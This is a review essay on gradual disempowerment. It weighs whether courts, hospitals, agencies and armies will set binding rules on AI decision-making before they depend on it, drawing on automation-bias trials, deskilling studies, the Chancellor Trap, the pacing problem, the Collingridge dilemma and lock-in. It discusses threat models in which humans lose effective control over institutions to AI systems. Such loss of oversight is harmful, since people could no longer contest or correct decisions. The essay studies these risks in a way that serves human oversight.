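# Will Government, Medicine, Law and Defense Set Rules for AI Decisions Before They Depend on Them?

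## The argument that slow adoption leaves time to set rules

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a takeover. Some skeptics answer that the institutions with the most at stake, such as courts, hospitals, government agencies and armed forces, adopt new technology slowly, which gives them time to decide which decisions must stay with people. Whether this answer holds depends on how fast these institutions delegate decisions to AI and how fast they write rules about it. Delegating here means letting AI systems do part or all of the work of making a decision, from giving advice to full automation. The hypothesis and the reply draw on separate bodies of writing, and the main text of each appeared in 2025.

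### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that large social systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but mostly because the systems need human labor and thought. Economies, cultures and states have never been able to run without these, so they have had to keep people reasonably well off and willing to cooperate. If AI removes that need, elections and other deliberate controls may survive but be much weaker.

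Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and that this dependence has historically pushed rulers toward public education and wider political rights. They contrast this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and can be less attentive to their citizens because they do not need their taxes.

Governments depend in the same way on the people who carry out their decisions. Officials use their judgment when they apply the law, even when a rule is rigid. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, and if a government does too much harm to the population it recruits them from, they could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Even a totalitarian regime needs people to staff its security services. People also write the law, and judges and lawyers interpret it, which keeps it understandable to those who must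 live under it. If AI systems came to draft and interpret the law, citizens might need AI help to find out what it requires. On this account, automating a benefits office also removes a check on the government, even though nobody intends that.

Kulveit and colleagues name three incentives for states to go ahead anyway. The first is geopolitical competition. A country that keeps people in charge of defense, economic development or regulation may fall behind a rival that gives more power to AI. The second is administrative efficiency. AI systems can process information around the clock and apply policies consistently, and they may be cheaper than staff after an expensive start. The third is enhanced control. An AI system that rulers successfully control takes no bribes, builds no power base of its own and never objects on grounds of conscience. Governments may therefore be poor protectors of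 human judgment, since the independence that lets officials protect citizens also gets in rulers' way.

In the milder outcome they describe, elections continue and elected politicians still pass the laws. But these politicians rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and tell them what the existing law is. People keep the authority to sign or approve decisions (formal control) but lose the practical ability to examine and change them (effective control).

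All of this rests on incentives and historical comparison. Kulveit and colleagues list measuring human influence among the research still to be done. Incentives alone also don't determine how fast a state automates, since a state can have every reason to automate and still take thirty years to do it.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI, like electricity and the internet, is powerful but slow to change how people work. The essay distinguishes four things that are often conflated in discussions of AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion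 is the wider social process by which adoption spreads, and it may require new organizational structures, norms and laws. For example, a new model that can summarize medical records is an invention, software that does this for hospitals is an innovation, and one hospital's purchase of the software is adoption. Diffusion has happened when hospitals in general have rearranged their work around the software.

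Narayanan and Kapoor argue that diffusion is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Their main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior or outcomes and make decisions about them based on those predictions. The list includes criminal risk scores and predictions of child maltreatment. Most of these tools relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a small set of hand-picked variables, and none used transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because testers cannot foresee every condition in which a complex model will be used, as hospitals learned from a sepsis-prediction tool made by the software company Epic. Regulation then enforces this caution. They predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks.

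The list is good evidence that institutions did not rush to replace old scoring formulas with newer models, but it dates from 2023 and covers single-purpose tools. It is much weaker evidence about doctors or caseworkers using general-purpose chatbots, which require no custom model and often no purchase. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The survey supports their point that access differs from use, but it is more than two years old and covers all work, not just dangerous work.

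Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that its classified capabilities and unusual dynamics need deeper study. Their work therefore does not support extending the argument to defense.

They restated the view in November 2026 with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani, when the three announced a new research organization. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still hold that human and organizational change, more than capability, will determine how fast society changes. They describe institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. They write that slowing change can provide valuable time, but that preserving the status quo should not become a goal in itself. For example, they accept that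 clinical trials hold back new drugs and ask next how to make the trials faster. So the best-known defenders of the claim that friction exists also want to reduce some of it, starting in medicine, one of the sectors where it is strongest.

### The four premises

A skeptic who wants to turn slow diffusion into an answer to gradual disempowerment needs four premises:

1. Friction slows delegation in government, medicine, law and defense. Friction is anything that slows adoption: regulation, liability, procurement rules, professional norms, old systems, habit.
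2. The friction lasts, even as AI improves and the pressure to use it grows.
3. Institutions use the time to set decision rights that bind. Decision rights are rules about who may make, approve, override or appeal a given decision, and they bind when they are in force and people obey them.
4. Delegation stays reversible until those rules arrive.

If all four hold, these sectors will have rules for AI decisions before they depend on AI to make them.

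Narayanan and Kapoor claim that friction in adopting AI is strong and will persist, a claim they limit to civilian work. It supports the argument that slow adoption leaves time to set rules, but their essay does not make that argument. They urge regulation without predicting that binding rules on who decides will come in time. They also recommend designing software so that people can undo what a system has done, which is different from a hospital being able to go back to working without the system.

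*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author labels "very rough", makes a more direct version of the argument from time. It argues that a sudden takeover by AI, or a coup by people who use it, might leave no time to respond once the danger was plain. Gradual disempowerment would unfold slowly enough for people to study it and respond better than they could today, perhaps with AI's help, so the notes conclude that work on it can wait. They also question whether delegation is bad in itself, since well-aligned AI might decide better than people do. This second objection disputes the harm rather than the urgency, and it needs none of the four premises.

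A hypothetical case shows why the argument from time needs all of its premises. Suppose a court system would take eight years to hand decisions about pretrial release over to an AI system, and the legislature would take five years to pass and enforce a law reserving those decisions for judges. The law would then take effect three years before the handover was complete. With little early friction, the handover might take only two years, and the law would come three years too late. Strong early friction can also weaken, for instance if a budget cut in the second year removes the staff who prepare the files, with much the same result. If the legislature never acts, or requires only that a judge sign whatever the system recommends, slow adoption only delays the handover. And if the court stops training pretrial officers in the third year, there may be nobody left to do the work by the fifth,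 even though the handover is incomplete. The court has then reached lock-in, where going back would take more money and effort than it is willing to spend. Rules could still come first if lawmakers moved fast enough to match rapid adoption, but slow adoption would not be the reason.

### Who disputes which premise

The two sides disagree less about what slows adoption today than their labels suggest. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and their best-known opponents, who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Both sides expected diffusion to stay fairly gradual until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best people but faster and cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues likewise accept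 that automating a state may be expensive at first. *Load-Bearing*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, comes from outside this debate and poses a more direct challenge. It finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. Mistakes in infrastructure can do serious harm, so this finding counts against the idea that danger reliably slows adoption, and against the hope that safeguards will keep up.

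The sharper dispute is over whether the friction will last. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the *AI 2027* writers at the AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make the supposed limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many of the limits come from law and institutions, so a better model cannot remove them. They add that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement, and in Asterisk they accept that strong AGI in use within a decade would mean the normal-technology view had failed or stopped being useful. Kapoor and colleagues now plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

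Friction could also fail without such a leap. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that the two reviewed in draft, raises the possibility that startups, lightly regulated countries or companies willing to ignore the rules will adopt first and outcompete everyone else. It reduces the normal-technology view to a prediction that AI has no fast path to abilities that break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to resist the temptation to take themselves out of the loop. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to gradually weaken that resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including theirs, for assuming that technology will advance without interruption.

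In Asterisk, signatories from both camps all say that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including government decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident than the skeptics who borrow from them that anyone will write and enforce such rules in time. They cite the trading curbs that followed the stock market's 2010 "Flash Crash" as proof that regulators can respond. But they also cite social media, where regulators were slow, and they concede that rapid adoption could leave regulators unable to intervene until too late. As of April 2025, they had seen no such case in consequential work, but they still called the slow pace of regulation a problem.

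The most obvious rule is to require a person to approve every AI decision, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect that the reviewer would end up approving decisions without scrutiny or that the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cutoffs. Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory human oversight of critical decisions but think it will be mostly a stopgap, because restrictions that sacrifice more value create stronger incentives to get around them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that institutions that regard human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will remove it as a matter of ordinary good management and will have little reason to write rules that protect it.

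The same paper denies most strongly that delegation stays reversible. It claims that deeper delegation erodes people's ability to do the work, and that the loss becomes permanent once they can no longer contest decisions. This is a theoretical claim about a world that already has human-level AI, so it needs evidence from real institutions before it counts for much here. Kulveit and colleagues are more guarded. They warn of a position from which recovery may be impossible, but believe that people can still intervene now. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and also lose, for good, every realistic means of restoring it. People routinely delegate decisions without coming anywhere near that point, because they keep the power to change the rules. But a single agency or hospital can be unable to reverse its delegation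 simply because doing so is too expensive, even while humanity as a whole remains firmly in charge.

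## What it means to delegate a decision to AI

A judge who looks up a statute with AI and a judge who lets AI set bail have both delegated something, but a rule that suits one would make little sense for the other. Delegation runs along a scale:

| Level | What the AI system does | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrieves | Finds and ranks documents or records | Reading them and doing everything else |
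| 2. Drafts | Writes up a decision or the facts behind it | Making the decision and correcting the text |
| 3. Recommends | Proposes an outcome | Reaching a decision, with the proposal as one input |
| 4. Decides subject to human review | Produces a finished decision | Checking it before it takes effect |
| 5. Decides alone | Produces a decision that takes effect at once | Handling complaints and changing the system |

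A person makes the final decision at levels 3 and 4. At level 3, a doctor makes the diagnosis and can take the software's suggestion into account, while at level 4 the software makes the diagnosis and the doctor checks it for mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a trial of level 5 in 900 people with diabetes, in which a system screened for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. The system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease.

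### Four hard cases

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and writes the note. This is level 2, because the doctor has already examined the patient and chosen a treatment. But that level understates the risk, since the next doctor may know the visit only from the note. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, reports a near miss in social care. A social worker used Copilot to summarize an assessment and found that the summary described something completely different. A participant in the study said the client might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker had not read the summary.

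A judge's order drafted with AI can be at level 2 or level 3, depending on whether the judge rules before asking for it. If the judge has already ruled and asks for an order recording the ruling, the AI is only drafting. But when the judge uploads the filings and asks for an order without ruling first, the AI's draft also proposes who should win, which makes it a recommendation even if the court calls the software a writing tool.

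An insurer's denial of treatment belongs at level 4 when software compares the request with the coverage rules and sends a denial to a doctor for approval. The doctor's task is to approve a finished result, though the insurer may prefer to call the output a recommendation because the doctor can refuse it. For the denial to count as level 3, the insurer would have to make the doctor read the chart and form a view of the case.

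A target list ranked by software goes beyond the level 1 ranking that a search engine does, because each entry is a recommendation to treat a particular person or building as a proper target. The order also matters, because staff who run out of time will never examine the bottom of the list. If officers only check the top entries for errors before a strike, the system has reached level 4.

### Formal and effective control

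The scale shows who does each part of the work, but it is a poor guide to who controls the outcome. A person can lose effective control as early as level 1 and still keep formal signing power up to level 4.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses a tool called Avola, which a public register of government algorithms describes as only advising caseworkers, who have the final say. A participant in the study noted that the register could not show the conditions caseworkers work under. They may not have time to disagree with Avola, and they may have to justify any disagreement in a report that quality-assurance staff check, while agreeing requires no report. The participant was describing a risk and did not measure how often this happens, but the example shows how an office can weaken caseworkers' effective control without changing their formal powers.

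*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what reviewers need for their oversight to be real. They must know that they may override the system, and doing so must not hurt their careers when managers measure output. They also need training on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and information about its confidence and limits when they decide. Even then, oversight also depends on which outputs reach the reviewers, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out.

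### The Chancellor Trap

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses the history of imperial China to explain how a ruler can lose effective control without giving up any authority. The loss starts with overload. An emperor could not read every report from a vast territory, so officials read them first and chose what he would see. Many AI systems make a similar selection when they search a collection of documents before answering a question. They score each document for similarity to the question and use only the top few. The reader does not see which documents were left out, or why.

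The next step is routing, which means controlling where information goes and when. Tang dynasty emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders past a slow civil service, and the eunuchs gradually gained the power to move some reports ahead of others. This let them influence decisions without forging anything. For example, news of a famine could not affect the emperor's decision to approve a military campaign if it arrived afterward. Niu sees the same mechanism in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm sent families it classified as high-risk into strict enforcement. Caseworkers could still review the files in theory, but in practice they could not overcome the presumption of fraud.

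The next step is to delegate the first draft of a decision. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of prime minister to concentrate power in the throne, which left more paperwork than one person could handle. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve a reply, but rejecting one took more work than approving it with a stroke of the brush, because he had to think the matter through again and write a new reply.

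In a modern office, the risk of blame also discourages officials from rejecting an AI's recommendation. An official who overrides the AI and is wrong bears full responsibility, while one who follows it can blame the system. The official still signs the decision, but another person or an AI has chosen the evidence, the timing and the wording.

The eunuchs and secretaries had ambitions of their own, but the argument holds even if AI has none, as long as checking its selections takes more effort than approving them. The resulting decisions are not necessarily bad. If the AI selects what the superior would have selected, the immediate harm is small, but the superior loses the ability to notice when the selection goes wrong.

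Niu tests one implication of this account across countries. If digital administration absorbs failures before the public hears of them, countries should have fewer AI failures on public record as their governments become more digital. Niu follows ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024, with 80 country-years of data, using a United Nations index of online public services and the AI Incident Database, which collects failures from news reports and other public sources. When a country's score on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.1, the probability that the database contained any incident from that country the next year was about ten percentage points lower. Niu found no clear link between the index and the number of incidents per person.

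This is weak evidence for the trap. Governments with better digital services may simply have fewer failures, and Niu concedes that the data cannot distinguish administrations with few failures from those whose failures go unreported. The main estimate falls short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and a second version that meets it is based on six countries. Online services are the only measure of capacity in this part of the test, although Niu presents the result as one about state capacity and digitalization. They are a poor measure of delegation, since a government can put its forms online without using AI to decide anything. The database also includes failures at private companies, and the test includes no observations of anyone signing a draft. Experiments with professionals come closer to testing the mechanism.

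### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of it in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the other half scored 84.9%. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. As Sánchez notes, it also had no untrained group, so it cannot show that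 training is useless.

Sánchez also reviews a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than tools in clinical use have. Readers can also be misled when the AI flags nothing. In a small British study of cancers that the AI had missed, ten breast-screening readers had a median detection rate of 71% when they worked unaided and 39% when the AI was on.

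Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumor cells made up more than 25% of a sample. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice, and in 29 they corrected a mistake because of good advice. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but it made the errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports harm from adopting a wrong prediction in only 12 of 5,264 observations. But the model was wrong only 120 times, so the pathologists adopted about one wrong prediction in ten. A hospital that counted errors per case could easily credit careful review for a low error rate that was due to the model's accuracy.

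Judges have shown more independence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, covers the first randomized field trial of a pretrial risk score, with a sample of 1,891. Judges followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. Other studies in the review found that judges often overrode the tools, and one found that a tool's influence declined over time. The review reports no evidence of over-reliance. However, these tools gave judges only a score or a short recommendation, so the results are weak evidence of how judges would treat a system that writes a complete order with reasons.

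Doctors do not always copy what AI gives them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had chatbot-prepared material from notes by doctors who did not.

Reviewers can also reject correct advice. In a trial of 50 doctors that Sánchez discusses, the median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Such results give a hospital under cost pressure a reason to drop the reviewer.

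### Loss of skill

Reviewers who cannot do a task themselves will struggle to check it. The most prominent evidence that AI use erodes skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*). Four Polish centers introduced a tool that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

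The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been hurried or tired. Osmani also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. The later group of patients had more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but was slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop. In a published reply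 to letters, they described their work as hypothesis-generating.

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Once a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may practice spotting them less and pay more attention to exposing the bowel wall fully or deciding what to do about a growth. This becomes unsafe when nobody maintains the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

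A later trial in Norway found no significant loss in doctors' unaided detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that was not statistically significant. The inexperienced group did not decline either, but three of its seven members performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year, single-center study that also found no decline in unaided detection, although the study team included developers of the AI tool.

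It therefore seems doubtful that experienced doctors lose their skills quickly, at least in colonoscopy. But the doctors in these studies had all done the work without AI first, so we can't tell from the results what happens to a generation that never does.

### When review becomes a signature

A reviewer may have very little time for each case, as at the Los Angeles County Superior Court. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check the paperwork before a judge grants it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court's staff receive up to 30,000 such requests a year, or up to 120 a day over 250 working days. The court's research attorneys spend an estimated four minutes on each, so 120 requests would take one attorney a full eight-hour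 day. The average file has about 55 pages, which leaves four to five seconds per page.

Law students who applied the legal requirements carefully took 14.1 minutes per case. At that speed, one attorney could handle 34 cases a day, and the court would need three and a half attorneys to keep up. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 judgments that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment. Another 10% should have awarded less, and 32% contained errors that needed correction before judgment. The court's staff had reviewed these cases by hand, so human review can be hurried even without AI.

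The researchers then built an AI assistant that makes a recommendation on each of seven legal requirements and cites the relevant passages. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. If the assistant shortened the 14.1-minute review by the same percentage, one attorney could carefully check about 46 cases a day, still far short of 120.

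Suppose the attorney checks only the cited passages, at 20 seconds per requirement. Each case then takes two minutes and 20 seconds, and the limit is about 205 cases a day. Beyond that, the attorney has to approve some findings without looking at the evidence. The attorney is only signing off on those findings, and would approve a wrong one as readily as a right one. If the court lost half its attorneys, it would reach this point at half the caseload. Debt buyers could also push it there by using AI to file more cases. Even below the limit, checking citations may not reveal a document that the assistant overlooked.

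### What carries over from human subordinates

Judges signed orders written by clerks, and ministers signed letters written by officials, long before AI. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) compares language models to bureaucracies and markets, which also reorganize relationships among people. On this view, the Chancellor Trap is a familiar problem of large organizations. Superiors inspect samples, hear appeals and dismiss people who do the job badly, which has given them some control over work they cannot redo themselves. Automation bias is not entirely new either. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice misled doctors to a similar extent whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

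Checking a sample of decisions carries over well from human staff to AI. An auditor can rerun a system on old cases or plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Niu recommends logging the documents that a system retrieved but left out, a record that few clerks could provide. Audits also reveal failures that no single user can see. Hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's sepsis-prediction tool before outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. But an audit needs skilled people with enough time, and its results may not hold after the supplier updates the model.

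An appeal works only if someone affected can spot the error and contest it. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in 6% of debt collection cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, made them prove they did not owe the money. Niu argues that this shielded the cabinet from the effects of its own policy until the scale of the injustice forced a royal commission. A person on a target list cannot appeal before the strike. An appeal also needs someone who will read the original file, because a second official relying on the same AI summary is likely to make the same mistake.

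Dismissal is harder to apply to AI than other ways of holding a clerk accountable. The threat of losing a job can make a clerk careful, but it has no effect on software. An institution can threaten to cancel the supplier's contract, which gives the company a reason to fix errors. Carrying out that threat is harder than firing a clerk, because every office that uses the system would lose it at once. The reviewer who signed the decision is the easiest person to punish. Niu borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which a person takes the blame for a system that someone else controls.

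## The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma and lock-in

Three older ideas about technology help explain whether rules about AI decisions come early enough. The pacing problem is that law changes more slowly than technology. The Collingridge dilemma is that people cannot foresee a technology's effects while it is easy to change, and find it hard to change once they know the effects. Lock-in explains why change becomes hard. As more offices come to depend on an AI system, canceling the supplier's contract gets harder, so the rules have to come early.

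### The pacing problem

In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes argued that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines the pacing problem similarly in the ASU News article *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). He adds that regulators have traditionally asked whether a product is safe and effective, while newer technologies also raise questions about privacy and autonomy. A medical regulator could therefore approve an AI diagnosis tool as accurate without considering whether a doctor must make the diagnosis.

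*The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) attributes the gap between technology and law to three causes. Growing computing power lets inventors keep combining old technologies into new ones, the public quickly gets used to new tools and expects better ones, and government has become more dysfunctional. The post appeared on Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most technology regulation. If its explanation is right, faster invention is only part of the problem, and a legislature could fall behind even a slow-moving technology.

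The evaluation organization METR now measures how fast AI is changing by giving models tasks and comparing the results with how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Suppose a regulator needs 20 months to turn a proposal into a rule in force. At the estimated rate, time horizons would double about 5.56 times (20 ÷ 3.6) in that period. If the best model had a one-hour time horizon when drafting began, the best model when the rule took effect would have a time horizon of about 47 hours.

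This figure depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 on the original tasks, and 131 days since 2023 on an updated set. Over 20 months, the first would mean a sevenfold increase and the second a 25-fold increase. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the updated set and estimated the times for the rest.

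The tasks are mostly software work with answers that a computer can check, and models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI designed for them were useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

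*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict, which the gap in length alone would not show.

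None of these figures measures how much courts or hospitals use AI. A hospital may run the same AI scribe for all 20 months while the best models improve 47-fold. But fast progress can make the wording of rules outdated. When AI can only find relevant cases, a court might draft a rule that requires judges to check every citation. By the time the rule takes effect, judges may be using software that writes whole orders, and a judge could check every citation in an order and still let the software decide the case. A rule that requires judges to decide cases themselves would last longer, because it applies whatever the software can do.

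### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a researcher in technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, changing it has become slow and expensive.

AI scribes could follow this pattern. When the first hospital buys one, nobody can know how ten years of software-written notes will affect the doctors who rely on them. By the time there is good evidence, hospitals may have built their billing around the notes and scheduled more patients per doctor, leaving doctors no time to write notes by hand.

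The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma can occur separately, although the Technology Liberation Front post calls the dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem with more stress on social causes. If a legislature could pass any law overnight, the pacing problem would disappear, but until a technology's effects appeared, legislators still wouldn't know which law to pass. The dilemma could also arise with software that had not changed in 20 years, if its harms took that long to emerge. Conversely, a technology can change faster than the law without creating the dilemma, as long as its effects are obvious and people can easily switch it off. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), an article about AI in robots, also treats the two as related but distinct.

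Slow adoption leaves time to set rules, but the Collingridge dilemma makes that time less useful, because legislators know least in the early years, when rules would be easiest to impose. The extra years help only if someone uses them to find out what the technology does, for instance by running trials or auditing the first offices to adopt it.

Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that people can easily correct, because he thought mistakes were unavoidable. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), trace this view to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by finding errors. Collingridge also distrusted methods that turn ignorance about the future into a probability. Some people instead conclude from the dilemma that governments should restrict new technologies until developers prove them safe.

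Collingridge defined the control cost of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. Where nobody can estimate this cost, he recommended the option with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if the decision is wrong. He also advised keeping several technologies available, choosing ones whose failures people can find and fix quickly, and avoiding decisions that cannot be made in small steps. His case studies included nuclear power and the American space shuttle, which needed years of preparation, a lot of capital and specialized infrastructure. These requirements can make such projects economical to run but very expensive to correct.

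Suppose a county is considering AI for its benefits offices. It could sign a ten-year contract for every office and dismiss most of its caseworkers, or it could start with two offices on a one-year contract and have caseworkers there keep deciding some claims without AI. The ten-year contract might well be cheaper per claim, but its control cost would be far higher. By Collingridge's reasoning, the county should start small even if it has no particular reason to expect the system to fail.

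Critics have objected that Collingridge treats technology and society as separate, as though people try to control a technology only after it is finished. He replied that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. Genus and Stirling find his treatment of politics more open to criticism. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or how they could influence decisions against more powerful interests. A benefits claimant, for example, takes no part in negotiating the county's contract. Genus and Stirling also see a tension between his preference for small steps and problems such as climate change that seem to need fast, large-scale action.

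These criticisms affect his remedy more than his diagnosis. The county can start small because it has no competitor, but an army that believes a rival is automating quickly may refuse to. Collingridge himself listed competition between firms or nations among the obstacles to correcting a technology, because competitors concentrate on improving the same technology and stop looking for alternatives.

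### Lock-in

The economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur offered an explanation of why change becomes expensive. David's 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard describes how typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that this kept QWERTY in place even though a better layout existed. Arthur's 1989 article modeled the idea mathematically using increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter.

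In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies. Suppose the buyers are hospitals choosing between record systems A and B. Half of them value A 10 points more than B, and the other half the reverse. Each earlier sale of a system adds one point to its value, because more nurses know how to use it and more hospitals can exchange files with it. At first every hospital buys the system it prefers, and the lead shifts by chance. But if A ever gets 11 sales ahead, those extra sales are worth 11 points, which outweighs a hospital's 10-point preference for B. From then on every hospital buys A. The order in which the early buyers happened to arrive has decided the outcome, even if B would have served hospitals better in the long run.

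Whether this happened with QWERTY is disputed. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that there was little good evidence that the rival keyboard was better. Their objection matters less for AI decisions, because going back can cost more than an institution will pay, whether or not the system is good.

Arthur's hospitals choose between two products, while an agency that delegates decisions chooses between AI and people, but increasing returns can work in much the same way. As more offices adopt the system, other agencies start sending files in its format, which makes the AI more useful. Colleges also train fewer caseworkers and experienced ones leave, so people who can make these decisions become harder to hire.

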